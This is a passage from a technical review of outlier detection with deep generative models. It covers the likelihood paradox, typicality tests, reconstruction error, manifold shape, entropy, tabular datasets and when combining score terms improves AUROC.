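Zhang and colleagues reply that coordinates do not matter if outliers lie outside the support of the inlier distribution, the region where its density is positive. Points outside the support have zero density in any coordinates. They find it plausible that outliers lie outside the support in standard image pairs, since nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution even with unlimited samples. If so, a perfect density model would detect every outlier, and the likelihood paradox would be due entirely to errors in trained models.

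Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images makes every density positive everywhere. This is correct, but the density at an outlier can still be extremely low. Suppose an outlier differs from every noise-free inlier by at least ten standard deviations of the noise per pixel value. Its density is then lower than a typical inlier's by a factor of about e^50 for each dimension. To reverse the ranking, new coordinates would have to stretch space e^50 times more around the inlier than around the outlier in every direction, which no ordinary image encoding does. The reply by Zhang and colleagues therefore still works approximately for perfect densities if outliers are that far away. Zhang and colleagues admit that their assumption of separate supports is untestable.

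Researchers also disagree about typicality. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposed a typicality test, but reported that success on the same pair of datasets varied drastically between models. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) also starts from the difference between the typical set and the region of highest density. On this view, a good model can give outliers a high density.

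Zhang and colleagues object that the choice of the typical set is arbitrary. They consider long sequences in which each entry is 1 with probability 75%. The typical set contains sequences with about 75% ones and excludes the all-ones sequence, even though it is the most probable sequence. Replacing a typical sequence with the all-ones sequence gives a set of the same size with slightly more total probability. Zhang and colleagues think typicality tests work because the tests correct for a known error of trained models, which give some outliers too much density.

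Such an error may raise the average NLL of inliers, the usual measure of fit, only slightly. In another of their examples, inliers are spread evenly over a million possible inputs. A model that wrongly moves 1% of the probability to 10,000 outliers makes each outlier slightly more probable than each inlier, but the average NLL of inliers rises by only 0.01. With 100 possible outliers, the same error raises it by about 0.0001. They also trained PixelCNN++ to give certain outliers a low density, and its likelihood on inliers remained high. The same kind of model can therefore fit inliers well and give those outliers a low density, but ordinary training does not produce this result.

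The dispute over whether the true density or the trained model is to blame makes limited difference to someone building a detector. In either case, outliers can have lower NLL than inliers, and a distance term is useful only if it helps distinguish those outliers from inliers.

### Outliers that reconstruct well

The distance term relies on inliers lying on the manifold and outliers lying off it. Osada and colleagues state this as an assumption of their method, but the evidence shows that it often fails for learned manifolds.

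Adding reconstruction error to likelihood can separate inliers from outliers less well than likelihood alone. The flows of Caterini and colleagues reconstructed images of clothes better than handwritten digits, even after training only on the digits (MNIST). Their best accuracy by likelihood after this training was 98%, which corresponds in the Gaussian model to a shift of about 4.1 and an AUROC of 0.998. If the reconstruction error had a shift of −2, a figure chosen only for illustration, an equally weighted sum of the two scores would have an AUROC of about 0.85.

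VAEs also have the weakness of reconstructing some outliers well. Xiao and colleagues show examples of a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 reconstructing house numbers surprisingly well, and of one trained on clothes doing the same for digits. A decoder trained on varied images apparently learns to draw edges and smooth patches in general, which is enough to reconstruct many simpler images.

Their own score keeps the decoder fixed, retrains the encoder on the single input under test, and measures how much the evidence lower bound improves. The encoder is already close to optimal for an inlier, so the improvement should be small. With CIFAR-10 as the inliers and SVHN as the outliers, this score had an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.193 for the likelihood. Retraining the decoder as well lowered the AUROC to 0.195, because a flexible decoder can fit any single image. With the decoder fixed, the AUROC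 was lower for photographs with a texture similar to CIFAR-10, at 0.691 for LSUN scenes and 0.714 for CelebA faces.

The same experiments show that adding a term can make a perfect score fail. The VAE's likelihood separated random static from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 1, but subtracting the compressed size lowered the AUROC to 0.032. Static hardly compresses, so the correction is large. It outweighed the difference in the VAE's NLL, which was only 1.86 bits per dimension higher for static than for CIFAR-10, compared with 5.33 for Glow.

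### Gaps, uncertain dimensions and shared manifolds

A well-trained model can also include the wrong points in its manifold because it can learn only certain shapes. Caterini and colleagues point out that their flows can learn only manifolds that are continuous deformations of ordinary d-dimensional space, which are in one piece and have no holes. Handwritten digits may form ten separate pieces, one for each digit. The learned manifold then has to connect these pieces, and any image on a connecting part has a reconstruction error of zero.

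Only the likelihood term can detect such an image, and only if it includes the volume factor. In the earlier example of two clusters on a curve, the latent NLL was lower in the middle of the gap than at the centre of a cluster. Both points lie on the curve, so their distance from it is the same. Without the volume factor, the outlier therefore scores no higher than the inlier on either term, and no increasing rule can flag it without also flagging the inlier. The volume factor corrects this, but it may be hard to compute accurately. Caterini and colleagues found signs that the matrix GᵀG was close to singular during training on images, and they suspect that the mismatch in shape was the cause.

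The dimension of the manifold is also uncertain. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) lists estimates of 26 and 11 for CIFAR-10, and 19 and 7 for SVHN, from two standard methods that use the distances between neighbouring data points. Such methods tend to underestimate high dimensions. Assuming too few or too many dimensions can weaken the distance term, which reduces the shift a and changes the best weight λ.

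Some outliers share the inliers' manifold because they are the same sort of object. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance in its features had an AUROC of only 0.537 because the features of dogs and cats overlapped. The training task did not require features that distinguish dogs from cats. To measure such overlap, they also trained a linear classifier to separate inliers from outliers using the features of both. Even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet images, its AUROC was more than 0.05 below 1 on an outlier set similar to ImageNet.

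They also tested a combined score, Hybrid-Add, which sums the normalised Mahalanobis distance and the classifier's highest class probability, with the signs arranged to agree. When the outliers were textures, it outperformed both of its component scores for some networks. It had no clear advantage on photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist or on the set similar to ImageNet. The Gaussian model predicts this pattern when shifts differ between outliers, although neither term in Hybrid-Add is a reconstruction error or a density of the image.

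A related experiment measured how much knowing the outliers helps. Choosing the number of principal components that worked best for each outlier set raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 0.10 on average. Components chosen for the outlier set similar to ImageNet made detection worse on textures and iNaturalist.

An attacker can deliberately make the scores of outliers overlap with those of inliers. Many adversarial images appear to lie slightly off the manifold, which is why Osada and colleagues could detect them. But an attacker who knows the detector can search for images that the classifier gets wrong, that the decoder can produce, and whose codes have ordinary density. Both terms of the score are then as low as they are for inliers, so changing the weight doesn't help. If the learned manifold is accurate, such an image may be an inlier that the classifier gets wrong,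 in which case the remedy would be a better classifier.

### Likelihood and the entropy of outliers

The sign of the likelihood shift b depends partly on entropy. For Kim and Yoon, adding noise with a standard deviation of about 0.01 to images of house numbers was enough to correct Glow's ranking. Entropy explains this figure if their pixel values run from 0 to 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.0105 then has an entropy of 3.47 bits per dimension. Adding an independent image to the noise cannot lower the entropy, and the average NLL under any model is at least the entropy of the data. The noisy house numbers must therefore have an average NLL of at least 3.47 bits per dimension, just above the 3.464 for CIFAR-10 images in the 2018 experiment.

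The same noise would raise the NLL of CIFAR-10 images too, so a practical method has to add more noise to outliers than to inliers without knowing which is which. Kim and Yoon's method, SPEM, compares the input with stored training images in the feature space of a pretrained network. It then adds noise with a standard deviation of (1 − c)α to the input, where c is the highest cosine similarity and α sets the overall strength, and computes the noisy input's likelihood under the flow. This corrected the ranking on ten pairs of datasets.

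SPEM worked about as well when its flow received only the noise and not the image, which casts doubt on how much likelihood adds to feature distance in its score. In that version, the flow's only information about the input is the strength of the noise, which depends only on c. The similarity could therefore have served as the score directly, and the experiment is better evidence for pretrained features than for flow likelihoods.

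### Why the paradox is rare in tables

Detecting outliers by likelihood is much easier in tabular data. Kim and colleagues tested a simple flow on all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a standard collection for anomaly detection. The flow's likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.836 for the best of 13 other detectors. Its AUROC was below 0.5 on only one dataset, measurements of yeast proteins, where it was 0.465.

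Their first explanation is dimension. Most of these datasets have fewer than 100 columns, compared with 3,072 values in a small colour image. If outliers have lower entropy and each dimension contributes a similar amount, the gap in log-likelihood grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, while random variation grows more slowly. To test this, they reduced images to different numbers of independent components:

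| Inliers vs outliers | 1,024 components | 256 components | 30 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.231 | 0.298 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | 0.084 | 0.204 | 0.349 |
| CelebA vs SVHN | 0.121 | 0.275 | 0.471 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-100 | 0.993 | 0.914 | 0.862 |

With fewer dimensions, the AUROC moves closer to 0.5, whether it starts above or below it. This weakens the paradox but does not remove it, so dimension can explain only part of the difference between image and tabular data.

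The second explanation is that columns in a table are less strongly related than neighbouring pixels. Kim and colleagues measure this by dividing the estimated intrinsic dimension by the number of values per input. The ratio is below 0.02 for four image datasets and between 0.39 and 0.81 for four tables they list. Of the 28 tables on which the flow was not among the two best detectors, 82% had a ratio below 0.5. They do not give the share for the other 19 tables, so we can't tell whether low ratios were more common among the 28.

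The kind of anomaly could also matter, because an entropy gap gives outliers higher likelihoods than inliers only if the outliers vary less, and anomalies in tables may more often be scattered, extreme records. Kim and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its average AUROC over all the tables, which requires labelled anomalies. They did this for every detector, so it should not change the comparison much, but the AUROCs themselves are somewhat inflated.

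Where the ambient likelihood works this well, a separate distance term has less to add. Šmídl and colleagues found that combining terms helped on some tables, which is consistent with this because they added an on-manifold likelihood to a reconstruction error.

### When adding a term helps

In the Gaussian model, suppose a detector already has a term with a positive shift a, and a second term has shift b and correlation ρ with the first. If b is greater than ρa, a small enough positive weight on the second term raises the AUROC. If b equals ρa, the best weight is zero. If b is smaller, every positive weight lowers the AUROC. Equal weights raise the AUROC only if b exceeds (√(2 + 2ρ) − 1)a, which is a stricter requirement.

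The table translates this into AUROCs for a first term that reaches 0.921 alone.

| Correlation | AUROC the second term needs for some positive weight to help | AUROC it needs for equal weights to help |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.721 |
| 0.5 | 0.760 | 0.850 |
| 0.9 | 0.898 | 0.910 |

Adding distance to an on-manifold likelihood meets the condition most easily when outliers lie far from the manifold, because that likelihood ignores distance by design. Adding distance to an accurate ambient likelihood does little, because that likelihood already includes it. When outliers reconstruct as well as inliers, distance adds little but noise. Adding a reversed term, such as the reconstruction error of a flow trained on digits and tested on clothes, worsens the separation at any positive weight if the terms are uncorrelated or positively correlated.

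Weights estimated from inliers can put the terms on a common scale and account for their correlation. But a and b describe the outliers, so inlier data alone cannot determine which of these cases applies.
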